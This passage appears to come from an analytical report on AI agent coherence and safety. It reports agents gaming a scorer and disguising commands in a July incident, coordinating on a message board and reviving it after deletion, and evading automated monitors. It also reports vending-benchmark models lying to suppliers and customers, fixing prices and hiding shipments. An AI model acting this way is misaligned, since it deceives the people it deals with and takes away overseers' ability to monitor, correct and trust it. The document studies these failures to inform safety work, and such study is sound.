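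The agents also developed rules for who controlled a shared resource. In one case, the agent in charge of a file stopped responding, and the file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections, and restored the file from its own copy. The first agent later returned and thanked the teammate. The rules didn't always work. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes of a riskier plan.

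This is strong evidence that written notes and other agents can replace much of what one long memory would do, but weaker evidence that they can replace coherence, because these agents were already good at long tasks. Many ran for days, and about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. Nobody has shown that a group of 2025 models, each prone to abandoning its work, could do the same.

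The agents were not self-sufficient either, because they ran on OpenAI's computers at its expense. The attack faded after many of them, including its main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended those runs.

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, describes another board, made up of about 18,000 posts that agents left on a public wiki. A separate group apparently wrote them.

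### Coherent agents that deceive

The vending-machine tests are evidence that coherence doesn't come with good conduct, so a more coherent agent may not be safe. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record balance, and Anthropic reports that it also fixed prices with rivals, lied to suppliers about exclusive deals and lied to customers about refunds.

Andon Labs described the conduct of several newer models in September. The table lists them from the highest balance to the lowest.

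| Model | Reported conduct |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against other agents |
| Grok 4.7 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

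The best agent was honest, so an agent doesn't need to lie to do well. But most of the others behaved badly while running the business competently. Newer versions also don't consistently behave better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models and said the model found ways to justify its behaviour to itself.

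Some of this misconduct depended on memory. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 for a soda. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discounted price it had asked for but not received. The new supplier matched the false price. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, and a note like that can lead a model to repeat one dishonest decision all year.

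To collude, agents must keep an agreement as well as make one. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The agent may have cheated on purpose or lost track of the deal. The sales figures would look the same either way, so only its reasoning and notes could show which happened.

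These results don't show how the models would treat real suppliers. The instructions tell the agent that only its bank balance will count and that it should do what it takes to maximise profit. Anthropic calls this wording unusually direct and is unsure how much of Opus 4.6's behaviour it explains. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) also notes that the business is only a simulation. Still, every model in the table ran the same simulation, and Astra came first without lying.

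### Accidents or consistent aims

Hägele and colleagues measured how scattered models' failures are. They expect that if capable models keep failing unpredictably, AI will occasionally cause something like industrial accidents but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Such accidents can still kill people. The kind of failure affects which precautions matter most, because backups and automatic cut-offs help against accidents, but an agent with a consistent aim may look for a way round them.

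The opposing view is that more capable systems will pursue goals more consistently, including goals that nobody intended. A curator for the forum LessWrong, commenting on the web version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, wrote that the July incident had been "already predicted long ago". Very capable agents had worked backwards from the uninteresting goal of passing a test and had ignored what the people who set the test wanted. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot.

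The incident supports the second view more than the first. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined in. In Hägele's terms, that is a high-bias, low-variance failure. But the agents' decisions aren't independent evidence, because most of the agents were copies of one model and all were reading the same messages.

Working as a group may itself make agents more consistent, because they can correct each other's random mistakes. But a group can still persist in a mistake that all its members share. When one agent wrongly predicted the next wave of resets, others soon showed that it was mistaken. None of them corrected the shared belief, which they got from the paper about ExploitGym, that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI's version had no such check, and the agents could have got full marks within hours by submitting answers they had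 already worked out. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the nonexistent check.

The incident does seem to have begun like an industrial accident, with faulty tasks, incomplete isolation, and agents that misunderstood the scoring. But the agents then acted in an organised and purposeful way, so a model's scattered errors on individual problems are a poor guide to the behaviour of many copies acting together.

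### What developers and evaluators look for

Anthropic relied on a version of the coherence argument when it released Opus 4.6. Its safety framework requires stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 4, for models that can do enough AI research on their own. Anthropic had planned to use benchmark scores to show that a model didn't need these protections, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached the limits the company had set. Anthropic instead relied mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled complex, long-horizon tasks, along with an employee survey. The model's weakness at long tasks was an important part of the case that it was below the threshold.

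Anthropic described such judgements as difficult and subjective. To avoid depending on them, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. These reports cover a model's safeguards as well as its abilities, so the case for safety rests less on what an agent can't do and more on whether someone would stop it. The same system card warns that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without triggering automated monitors.

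According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which summarizes METR's pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments, meaning agents running outside their developer's control. Starting such a deployment takes much less coherence than keeping it going for months, so the finding doesn't settle whether limited coherence still constrains longer, more dangerous deployments.

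The summary also reports that monitors caught more than 80% of attempts in artificial scenarios. This suggests a different reason long projects might be safer. If a monitor has an independent 80% chance of catching each suspicious act, an agent has a 20% chance of going undetected after one act but only a 0.8% chance after three. A perfectly coherent agent would face the same odds. This protection works only if the monitor is running and someone responds to its alerts. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later.

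### What persistent memory changes for safety

When an agent keeps its plans in written notes, people can read them. Andon Labs could quote Grok's policy on duplicate shipments because Grok had written it down, and investigators could reconstruct much of the July incident from the board. If agents instead learned by changing their weights during a task, nobody could open a file and read what they had learned.

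Reading the notes takes a lot of work. The board contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them encoded fragments of files. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of computing in six days on site, and they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, for much of the reading. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. A commenter on the investigation fears that coordination will become hard to spot in any single transcript, even when a monitoring system sends the right alerts. Each agent's part may look harmless, so a monitor would have to compare many agents' notes.

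People can also trust a record only if the agent couldn't alter it. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents deliberately disguised what a command did. The investigators found only small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. A developer would do better to keep the main log somewhere the agent can't write, and to treat the agent's own notes as its account of events.

Notes also pass on mistakes, as Claude Opus 4.8's notes did in the simulated online shop. The founder of the message board wrongly told its successor that the scorer was strict, and the successor organised much of its work around that belief. The agents had little chance of finding out it was false, because each agent's run ended when it submitted an answer.

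Somebody could plant a false note on purpose. Any agent could post to the board under any name, and on July 13 one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action it had not intended. Some agents responded by signing their messages cryptographically, which let others check that two messages came from the same author. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature shows only who wrote a note, so it would not have exposed the error about the scorer.

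Deleting a shared store may not help for long. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the cache and erased an earlier message board. The next agents started on the evening of July 7, and within about 20 hours some had found a way to exchange messages again. When a store survives, new agents can continue what earlier ones began. After July 13, a later group found the board and began signing its messages as the first group had done.
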